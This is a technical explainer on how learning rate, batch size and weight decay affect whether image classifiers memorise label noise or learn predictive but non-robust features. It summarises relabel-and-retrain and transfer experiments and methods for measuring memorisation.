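# How learning rate, batch size and weight decay decide whether a neural network memorises label noise or learns predictive but brittle features

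## What a network can learn from its training data, and the settings that steer it

A neural network classifier is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat". Its output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. To train the network, engineers run labelled examples through it and change the weights a little at a time so that the outputs come closer to the given labels. They then check the trained network on a test set, which contains examples from the same source that were not used in training. Training accuracy is the share of training examples for which the network's output matches the given label, and test accuracy is the same measure for the test set.

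A network can reach high training accuracy in different ways. It may learn a pattern that holds on new data and still works after small changes to the input, such as the outline of a cat. It may learn a pattern that also holds on new data but is so faint that a tiny, well-chosen change to the pixels removes it. Or it may fit label noise, meaning training examples whose given label is wrong, either by accident or because an experimenter changed it. When the errors are random, one wrong label doesn't help the network predict another, so it can only fit these examples one by one. A single network can do all three at once, and how much it does of each depends partly on the data and partly on a few settings that the engineer controls: the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the optimiser and the weight decay.

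### Useful features and robust features

The usual vocabulary for predictive patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes and write the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, for example a score for how furry an animal looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if

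E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over all inputs and true labels that the source of the data could produce. In words, f tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1. Because the average runs over the whole source and not just the training set, a coincidence among the training examples does not count.

A feature is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker may change each input within a stated limit, for instance by at most ε per pixel:

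E[smallest value of y·f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker may change within the limit, so a figure for it means little unless the limit is stated.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses artificial data to show how a feature can be highly predictive yet fragile. Each input contains one strong measurement, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and many weak measurements, each of which is the label times a small constant, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. If there are 10,000 weak measurements and the constant is 0.03, any one of them has the right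 sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging them all leaves the signal at 0.03 but divides the noise by 100, to 0.01, so the average sits three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.06 against the label, a small change compared with the noise in each one, moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so it now predicts the wrong label.

| Feature | Correlation with label | Correlation under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
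|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak measurements | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong measurement | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary training favours the average because it is the better predictor. Ilyas and colleagues make the more general point that the standard training objective rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on their data any classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against this attacker. More training data would not help, because the fragility comes from the distribution the data are drawn from.

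For real photographs, the evidence for predictive but brittle features is experimental. In the relabel-and-retrain test, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on adversarial examples labelled with the attack's target class, and these networks did well above chance on ordinary images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition is looser than the intuition behind it, but argue that their experiments rule out such artificial constructions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these noise-like features are useful in the sense that ordinary image features are.

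### Memorising wrong labels

A network memorises label noise when it predicts the wrong labels given to mislabelled training examples more often than chance errors would explain. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". A network that has learned only what cats look like predicts "cat", which lowers its training accuracy. If it predicts "dog", that is probably because it was trained on that example.

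Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, note that researchers share no single definition of memorisation. The one that fits best here is Feldman's, which compares networks trained with and without a given example:

memorisation = Pr[correct match to the given label, trained with the example] − Pr[the same, trained without it].

If 98% of networks answer "dog" after training on the mislabelled cat and 3% do so after training without it, the memorisation score is 0.95. An unusual photograph with a correct label can also score high, and memorising such rare cases can help networks classify similar new ones. A high score therefore shows memorisation, but we can call it memorised noise only if we also know that the label is wrong.

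### One training step

Most of the settings appear in a single formula. At each step the computer picks a small random group of training examples, the batch, and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the given labels. It then calculates the gradient g, which gives for each weight the rate at which the batch's average loss rises as that weight increases. The weights w then change as follows:

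new w = w − η·g − η·λ·w.

This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. The last term is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and λ sets its strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.99995 per step, which alone would shrink a weight by about 39% over 10,000 steps. The shrinkage depends on η times λ, so lowering the learning rate in this formula also weakens the weight decay per step.

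Learning-rate decay, also called annealing, means lowering the learning rate η during training, in steps or smoothly. It is unrelated to weight decay, despite the similar name. A schedule that starts at 0.1 and multiplies by 0.95 after every epoch (one pass through the training set) reaches about 0.008 after 50 epochs. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD is the simplest, while others, such as Adam, adapt the step size for each weight separately.

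The batch size B affects each step through the gradient g. A batch is a sample of the training set, so its gradient differs at random from the gradient over the whole set. Gradient noise is the part of each step that comes from this difference. When the training set is much larger than the batch, the variance of the batch gradient is proportional to 1/B (*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2020). The step multiplies the gradient by η, so each step contributes noise with variance proportional to η²/B. The number of steps needed to move the weights the same distance is proportional to 1/η, so the total variance over those steps is proportional to η/B.

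Doubling the learning rate η and the batch size B together should leave SGD training roughly unchanged. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) derives this by approximating SGD as a continuous random process that depends on the two settings only through the ratio η/B. The derivation fails when the steps are too large for the approximation, and it doesn't cover adaptive optimisers. For those, *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a rule in which the learning rate scales with the square root of the batch size.

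### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the then-common view that large networks succeed because their design, or the regularisation used in training, keeps them from fitting noise. Regularisation here means weight decay, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the data, such as crops). The researchers replaced the training labels with random ones and trained standard networks on them without retuning any settings.

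They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures below are for two versions of Inception, an image-recognition design.

| Data | Labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | crops, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | true | none | 100% | 85.75% |
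| CIFAR-10 | random | none | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| ImageNet | true | none | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | none | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| ImageNet | random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |

Networks trained on random labels fitted almost the whole training set, although their test accuracy was necessarily at chance level. Dropout and weight decay barely reduced this fit, and training didn't take much longer than on true labels. However, AlexNet, an older design, failed to converge on random labels with weight decay on, so weight decay can matter for some networks. Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing. At intermediate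 levels, the networks were evidently learning real patterns and memorising noise in the same run.

This experiment, now a decade old, showed that large networks can memorise an entire training set, and the result is no longer in dispute. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still uses it to introduce the puzzle of why such networks generalise at all. The experiment did not show how much a network memorises when most labels are correct, and later work found that networks usually learn simple patterns before they fit the noise. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished the work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, they added that fitting every training example, including noisy ones, does not necessarily conflict with good performance on new data.

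### Why test accuracy and brittleness are ambiguous

Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned. Robust and non-robust features both predict labels on unaltered images, so a high score doesn't show which kind the network uses. It may not reveal memorised noise either. *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* reports that networks can reach almost zero training error on noisy labels and still do well on ordinary test images, yet remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The paper also identifies wrong labels in CIFAR and in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the problem is not confined to artificial noise.

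A network can be brittle even when its training data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran showed this with images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, so the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common image network, on 10,000 such images until it reached 99.9% training accuracy, which required fitting the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. When training stopped after one epoch, the network was robust. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network first finds the correct boundary and later has to become very steep to produce different outputs for nearly identical images.

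Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the example in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. So both causes are real, and the remaining disagreement is about how much each contributes in a given case.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure the mixture. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and checked each adversarial example against four copies trained from different random starting weights. If the attack also shifts the copies' outputs, it has probably altered a feature that all of them learned. This test is closely related to transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network also fools another, separately trained one. With a limit of 3/255 of the pixel range, about 40% of successful attacks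 shifted the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual distance between images of the two classes. With a limit of 8/255, the share was 0.2%. The apparent cause of brittleness therefore depends on the strength of the attack. An attack that barely affects the copies points to a flaw specific to one set of weights. Memorised labels might explain that flaw, but so might other causes.

### Shortcuts are a different failure

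A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is missing or misleading elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. It also describes a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan. The network combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, and its predictions were reasonable until it was given scans from new hospitals. An ordinary test set will not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the label there too.

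Grass is hardly a fragile pattern, however, since changing each pixel by a few parts in 255 does not turn a meadow into a beach. A non-robust feature may keep predicting labels in photographs from anywhere in the world and fail only when someone deliberately alters the pixels. The categories can overlap, and Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning. But fixing one failure can worsen the other. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a simple linear model under adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered in the most damaging way allowed. Under two common limits on those alterations, adversarial training made the model rely more on spurious features, their term for patterns like grass. They also showed that a spurious correlation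 can improve robustness to attack, provided it persists in the test data.

Researchers often use experiments on shortcuts as evidence about non-robust features, and vice versa. If a higher learning rate makes a network rely less on the background of an image, that is a finding about shortcuts. It doesn't show whether tiny changes to the image are less likely to change the network's predictions, which only an adversarial attack can test.

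## Testing whether a network relies on predictive but non-robust features

A network's brittleness may come from predictive but fragile patterns or from flaws in one set of weights. Two tests help separate these cases. The transfer test checks whether an adversarial example made for one network also fools others. The relabel-and-retrain test checks whether a new network can learn anything useful from the small changes an attack makes.

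### How the relabel-and-retrain test works

Ilyas and colleagues carried out the test in five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Change each image slightly so that the network predicts the target class.
4. Give the changed image the target class as its label.
5. Train a fresh network, starting from random weights, on the changed images and new labels. Then measure its accuracy on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

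For the third step they used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. PGD keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in small steps that lower the loss for the target class. If a step takes the image beyond the allowed limit, PGD moves it back within the limit. On CIFAR-10 they ran 100 steps with a limit of 0.5 on the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, so a change of this size spread evenly would alter each value by about 0.009, or 2.3/255.

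A picture of a dog still looks like a dog after this treatment, but its label may now be "frog". If a network trained on such pictures recognises ordinary frogs, it must have learned something about frogs from the small changes.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target version, every class is equally likely, so before the attack nothing in an image predicts its new label. In the fixed-shift version, each image gets the label of the next class on the list, so in CIFAR-10 every bird is labelled "cat". The visible, robust features then predict the new labels, but they mislead the network on ordinary test images. A network that learns the visible shapes will call birds "cat" and get almost every test image wrong. It can score well only if it relies more on the attack's faint changes than on the shapes.

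| Training data for the fresh network | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet ones. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, and 118 of the 203 are dogs, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58% if the test images keep those proportions.

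On the fixed-shift CIFAR-10 data, the fresh network matched the correct test labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the changed images with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change when an image is slightly altered. The fresh network then matched the correct labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, as expected if it had learned the visible shapes. The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks scored 55% after random-target training and 44% after fixed-shift training.

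### Robust features can leak into the random-target version

In the random-target version, a network can still learn from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues show this with a single feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack that can move it by at most 0.1 never changes its sign, so the feature is robust. Random labelling makes its correlation with the new label zero, but the attack then shifts every image towards its new label. Cats labelled "cat" move to 1.1 and dogs labelled "cat" move to −0.9, so images labelled "cat" now average 0.1, while those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A fresh network can learn from that difference. With a fixed shift between the two classes, every image labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would misclassify unmodified images.

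Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a linear model only on these. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixels, and its robustness can be confirmed by calculation. With random-target data, the model scored 23.5% on ordinary test images. Robust features can therefore account for at least that much of the accuracy, and a nonlinear model might extract more. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure. Ilyas and colleagues report a total of 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so leakage could account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. With fixed-shift data, the linear model scored 6.81%, below chance, and Goh found no evidence of leakage.

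The fixed-shift result is therefore the stronger evidence, and it also helps with the dispute over definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described "contaminated" features, which combine a useful robust signal with a useless fragile one. They meet the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although nothing predictive in them is fragile. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a fixed-shift attack would flip only the useless part. The useful part would stay attached to the wrong label, so the fresh network would fail on ordinary images. The network reached 43.7% accuracy on them, so contaminated features can't explain the result.

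### Attacks that fool one network and teach nothing

Nakkiran repeated the fixed-shift test on CIFAR-10 and then designed attacks for which it fails. An ordinary attack lowers the attacked network's loss for the target class. Nakkiran's attack minimises a sum instead:

attacked network's loss for the target class + average loss of ten other networks for the correct class.

The ten networks have the same design (ResNet18) and task as the attacked network but start from different random weights. If a change adds a pattern that all the networks use, the second term rises, so the attack tends to find changes that fool only the attacked network. Nakkiran then tested the resulting images on a newly trained network outside the ten, and counted a transfer only when that network predicted the same target class. The L∞ limit in the table caps the change to each pixel value separately.

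| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Fresh network, correct labels | Fresh network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ limit 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ limit 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

New networks trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples scored far below the 10% expected from guessing. They had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, as their accuracy on the shifted labels shows, and had learned almost nothing from the small changes to the images. The same network is therefore vulnerable both to attacks that use shared, predictive features and to attacks that don't, and the tester's choice of attack determines which kind they find.

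Engstrom and colleagues replied that the finding fits their claim that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing flaws in individual networks won't remove every adversarial example. They also pointed to an earlier experiment with five network designs, in which the designs more vulnerable to attacks made for a ResNet-50 also learned more from the ResNet-50's fixed-shift data. Nakkiran's attacks, which don't transfer to other networks or provide useful training data, fall on the same trend line.

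Engstrom and colleagues also argue in their reply, less securely, that networks trained on fixed-shift data favour the non-robust features over the robust ones, citing the gap between 43.7% and 16.2%. But Nakkiran's ordinary L∞ attack produced the opposite preference, with 40.4% for the shifted labels and 23.7% for the correct ones. Nakkiran used a different network, a larger limit and only ten attack steps, any of which might explain the reversal. A score of 23.7% is still much higher than the visible shapes alone would give.

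Crawford and colleagues confirmed the main pattern in 2026. Fresh networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed shift, while those trained on non-transferring examples scored 11.3% and 7.8%. They also found a quick way to distinguish the two kinds of example, which was to apply the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time. Non-transferring ones kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the original class. This check needs no extra networks, but it works only if the network was trained with such alterations, and the result depends on how strong they were.

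### Adversarial squares: brittleness from memorised noise

Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, known as "adversarial squares", traces brittleness to memorised label noise.

Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and random noise shifts each pixel value by up to 0.1 in either direction from +1 (white) or −1 (black). Every value in a white image is at least 0.9, so a classifier that only checks whether the average value is above zero can withstand changes of almost 0.9 to each pixel.

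Nakkiran trained the ResNet18 on its 10,000 images for 20 epochs, or about 1,600 steps, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 128. With 10% of the labels wrong, a network that had learned only to tell black from white would match about 90% of them. Nakkiran's matched 99.9%, so it must have memorised nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong labels. It was robust after the first epoch, but by the end a change of 0.01 per value could fool it.

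The effect requires both pixel noise and wrong labels. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, and no network could give some of them a different label. If every label were correct, the simple rule would fit the data. Engstrom and colleagues note that standard networks stay robust here if there is no label noise or overfitting. The network can separate a mislabelled white image from its correctly labelled neighbours only by its pixel noise. Two white images never differ by more than 0.2 in any pixel value, so the network's output has to change steeply over a short distance to fit the wrong labels.

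A rough calculation shows why even 0.01 is enough. Suppose that near a given image the network's output depends on a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights that all have size w but differ in sign. The pixel noise has a standard deviation of about 0.058 per value. Its random shifts partly cancel, so it typically moves the sum by

0.058 × √3,072 × w ≈ 3.2w.

An attacker can choose the direction of each shift so that nothing cancels. A change of 0.01 per value then moves the sum by

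0.01 × 3,072 × w ≈ 31w,

almost ten times as much. A real ResNet18 is not a weighted sum, but the same imbalance applies: if a network is sensitive enough to pick out single images by their noise, a coordinated change much smaller than that noise can overwhelm it.

Nakkiran published just one set of training settings for the squares, with a learning rate a hundredth of Adam's usual default. Only a sweep over the settings could show whether a higher rate, a different batch size or more weight decay would have prevented the damage.

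*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, independently replicated the relabel-and-retrain experiment. Nakkiran found that the effect persisted across many variants and changes of hyperparameters.

### What are the non-robust features?

Many later researchers accept that fresh networks can learn from adversarial changes but disagree about what they learn. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treated the relabel-and-retrain test as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network only on unaltered images that another network had misclassified, using those wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues suggest how this could happen. A partly accurate network may associate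 green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on this mistake learns that green suggests frog, which is often true. A model's wrong labels can therefore carry real information, unlike random labels. In the relabel-and-retrain test, the experimenter chooses the labels, so the information has to come from the changed pixels, but the fresh network still learns features that the original network had already learned.

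How useful those features are may depend on the training method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* used a related procedure to build a version of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, that kept only the features an ordinary network uses. Networks trained on it with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy that the same method achieves on the original photographs. The figure was only 7.4% for contrastive learning, which first trains a network without labels by matching altered copies of the same image. When the dataset kept a robust network's features instead, the figures were 88.0% and 77.5%. This is a good reason not to equate non-robust features with the shapes and textures people see, but it doesn't undermine the original result for networks trained on labelled images, which are the ones the test examines.

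Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, so that activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the network more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet is less direct because Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition there, but PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. They think the relabel-and-retrain test works because the attacks contain interfering combinations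 of features that are useful in their own right.

This account also changes how to interpret the transfer test. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in artificial settings, transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their internal arrangements of features became more alike. If networks trained on the same data tend to arrange their features in the same way, they may share a weakness even when the data contain no separate fragile pattern. The paper also finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

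Crawford and colleagues found some evidence that training methods can affect one cause of brittleness without changing another. They tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 3/255, it cut the share of successful attacks that barely affected other networks from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average L2 change needed to alter features that the networks share stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method seems to have removed many flaws specific to one set of weights but left the non-robust features as fragile as before.

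Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random-target version of the test to five medical datasets, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Newly trained networks beat chance on all five, for example with 59.24% against 11% on tissue images. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features alone, but Goh's leakage result means robust features may have contributed. In the same study, ordinary corruptions such as blur and contrast changes greatly reduced these networks' performance. On four of the five datasets, adversarially trained networks performed better under such corruptions than ordinarily trained ones, so non-robust features can fail without any attacker.

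### Interpreting the results and estimating the cost

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift, fresh network well above chance on correct labels | The attack changed predictive, non-robust features that the original network uses | How much of the original network's accuracy depends on them |
| Random targets, fresh network above chance | The changes carry information about the classes | How much of that information is robust |
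| Fixed shift, low score on correct labels and high score on shifted ones | The fresh network learned mostly visible shapes | Whether another attack would reveal non-robust features |
| Attack transfers to separately trained networks | The networks share a weakness | Whether it comes from the data or from similar internal arrangements |
| Attack fools only one network | The flaw belongs to one set of weights | Whether memorised labels caused it, which requires a count of those labels |

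The relabel-and-retrain test takes a lot of computing. One attack step takes about as much as one training step on the same images, so running 100 steps over the whole training set takes roughly as much as 100 epochs of training. The tester also has to train both the original network and the fresh one. Ilyas and colleagues searched over 24 combinations of learning rate, batch size, learning-rate drop and data augmentation, and Mouton and colleagues ran 32 combinations per dataset.

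Tuning is also difficult. Engineers normally use a validation set, data held back from training, to choose settings and decide when to stop. Here the validation images have labels altered in the same way as the training images, so accuracy on them doesn't predict accuracy on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported accuracy at the end of training rather than the highest accuracy reached.

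Anyone using the test to compare two learning rates should change the rate only for the original network and keep the attack and the fresh network's settings the same. Otherwise a difference in the score might reflect how well the fresh network trained. The transfer test takes much less compute, since it needs only one more trained network and an attack on the test images. For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a ten-step attack takes about as much compute as two epochs of training.

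## Measuring how much label noise a network has memorised

When an attack fools only one network, memorised wrong labels may be the cause. Confirming this requires counting the wrong labels the network has memorised, but in most datasets nobody knows which labels are wrong. The simplest solution is to add some wrong labels on purpose.

### The noise-injection test

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a known fraction of the training examples at random, for example 10%.
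2. Replace each chosen example's label with a wrong one, drawn evenly from the other classes, and keep a list of the changes.
3. Train the network with the settings under study.
4. At every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), run the training images through the network without updating it, and record three numbers:
   - A, the accuracy on correctly labelled examples
   - M, the share of mislabelled examples that the network predicts as their wrong given label
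   - R, the share of mislabelled examples that it predicts as their true class

Because the wrong labels are random, a network can raise M above chance only by memorising them. The chance rate replaces the second term in Feldman's memorisation score, so there is no need to retrain the network without each example.

Many researchers draw the new labels from all classes, including the true one. With ten classes, about a tenth of the examples chosen for relabelling then keep their correct label. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) uses this method, so its "50% noise" on CIFAR-10 means about 45% wrong labels. The tester has to exclude the unchanged examples, or correct answers on them will count as memorisation.

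Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images in ten classes, and 5,000 of them have wrong labels. At some checkpoint, the network predicts the true class for 4,300 of the 5,000, the wrong given label for 400 and some other class for 300. So R is 86% and M is 8%. If the 700 errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 78 would match the given label by chance. That would make M 1.6%, a fifth of the observed 8%, so the network has begun to memorise the wrong labels.

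If the network is also right on 95% of the other 45,000 images, its training accuracy is

(1 − noise rate) × A + noise rate × M = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 86.3%.

A network that predicted the true class of every image would score exactly 90%, which is one minus the noise rate. A score clearly above 90% therefore shows some memorisation, because correctly labelled images can contribute at most 90 points. At 93%, M must be at least 30%. A score below 90% does not rule out memorisation, because errors on correctly labelled images can offset the memorised labels. In the example, those errors lower the score by 4.5 points and the matched wrong labels add back only 0.8. With A fixed at 95%, M could rise to 45% before training accuracy reached 90%.

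### How the three numbers change during training

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed these quantities in a small fully connected network. They trained it on MNIST for 200 epochs, using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 256. The table gives averages over ten runs per noise rate.

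| Wrong labels | Training accuracy, epoch 5 | R, epoch 5 | Epoch when M reaches 10% | Epoch when M reaches 50% | Final M | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.0% | 96.3% | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 59.1% | 95.7% | 12.0 | 20.1 | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 39.3% | 93.8% | 11.8 | 20.9 | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 82.8% | 10.3 | 23.2 | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

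At epoch 5, the network predicted the true class for almost 94% of the mislabelled images, and M was at most 3%, so the training accuracy of 39% was not a sign of failure. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before M began to climb. Recording R separately is also useful, because M and R need not add up to 100%. With 80% noise, around epoch 16, the network put 36% of the mislabelled images in a class that was neither the true one nor the given one.

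Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found the same order in small language models trained to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000 the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the wrongly labelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it switched to the wrong answers in its training data. Du and colleagues do not claim that this order is universal, and they give grokking as a counterexample, in which a network generalises only after it has memorised much of its training data.

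By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved new sums almost perfectly. At an intermediate layer, Du and colleagues could read out the correct digit for about half of the memorised sums, and the wrong digit for only about a tenth. A high M therefore doesn't mean the network has lost the useful pattern.

### Correcting for chance

Dividing the errors evenly among the wrong classes works only if the network's errors are spread evenly. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested noise that always moves a label to the next class, so that a mislabelled 3 is always labelled "4". With 40% of labels changed this way, M was already 21.0% after one epoch, although the network had memorised almost nothing. It was predicting the next class for some examples of every class, whether or not their labels were wrong.

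Their correction estimates chance from the network's own confusions. For each mislabelled example, take all training examples with the same true class and find the share that the network predicts as that example's wrong label. The average of these shares is M_chance, and the corrected score is

κ = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance).

Here M_chance was 19.4%, so κ was about 2%. In the earlier example of 50,000 images, the network makes 2,950 errors, or 5.9%. Spreading these errors evenly over nine classes gives an M_chance of 0.66% and a κ of 7.4%. The rougher figure of 1.6% for M_chance was higher because it counted the memorised examples among the chance errors.

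Baygorrea and Gomes also define a measure from information theory. Let Y be the true class, Ỹ the given label and Ŷ the prediction. Then

M_I = I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y).

The denominator is the uncertainty about the given label that remains when the true class is known. The numerator is how much the prediction reduces that uncertainty. M_I is 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the noise and 1 if they determine the given label completely. Because M_I measures information rather than a share of examples, it is about 0.025 in the 50,000-image case with errors spread evenly, although M is 8%.

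In the main set of 89 MNIST runs, M_I rose almost in step with M, with a median rank correlation of 0.993. By epoch 200, M_I had reached between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set. It was at most 0.031 on test images with newly drawn wrong labels, which the network could not have memorised. The main advantage of M_I is that it needs no chance correction. With 40% next-class noise, M passed 10% at epoch 1.8 on average, κ at epoch 6.9 and M_I at epoch 11.0, though part of the gap between κ and M_I is due to their different scales.

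The measure requires the true labels, so it refines the noise-injection test but can't replace it when the wrong labels are unknown. It also added little to A and M in these runs, because its value was close to a lower bound calculated from those two accuracies. All the evidence comes from one network design, two small image datasets and artificial noise.

In *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, Harutyunyan (2023) applies a similar idea to the weights instead of the predictions. He proves that a network must make more training errors when its weights contain less information about the label noise.

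### Finding wrong labels without a list

If nobody knows which labels are wrong, the losses at an early checkpoint are a good way to find them. Before memorisation starts, the network's predictions still differ from most wrong labels, so those labels have high losses. In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST runs, a wrong label had a higher average loss over the first 10 epochs than a correct one 97.7–99.9% of the time. With 80% noise and the loss averaged over 50 epochs, this fell to 72%.

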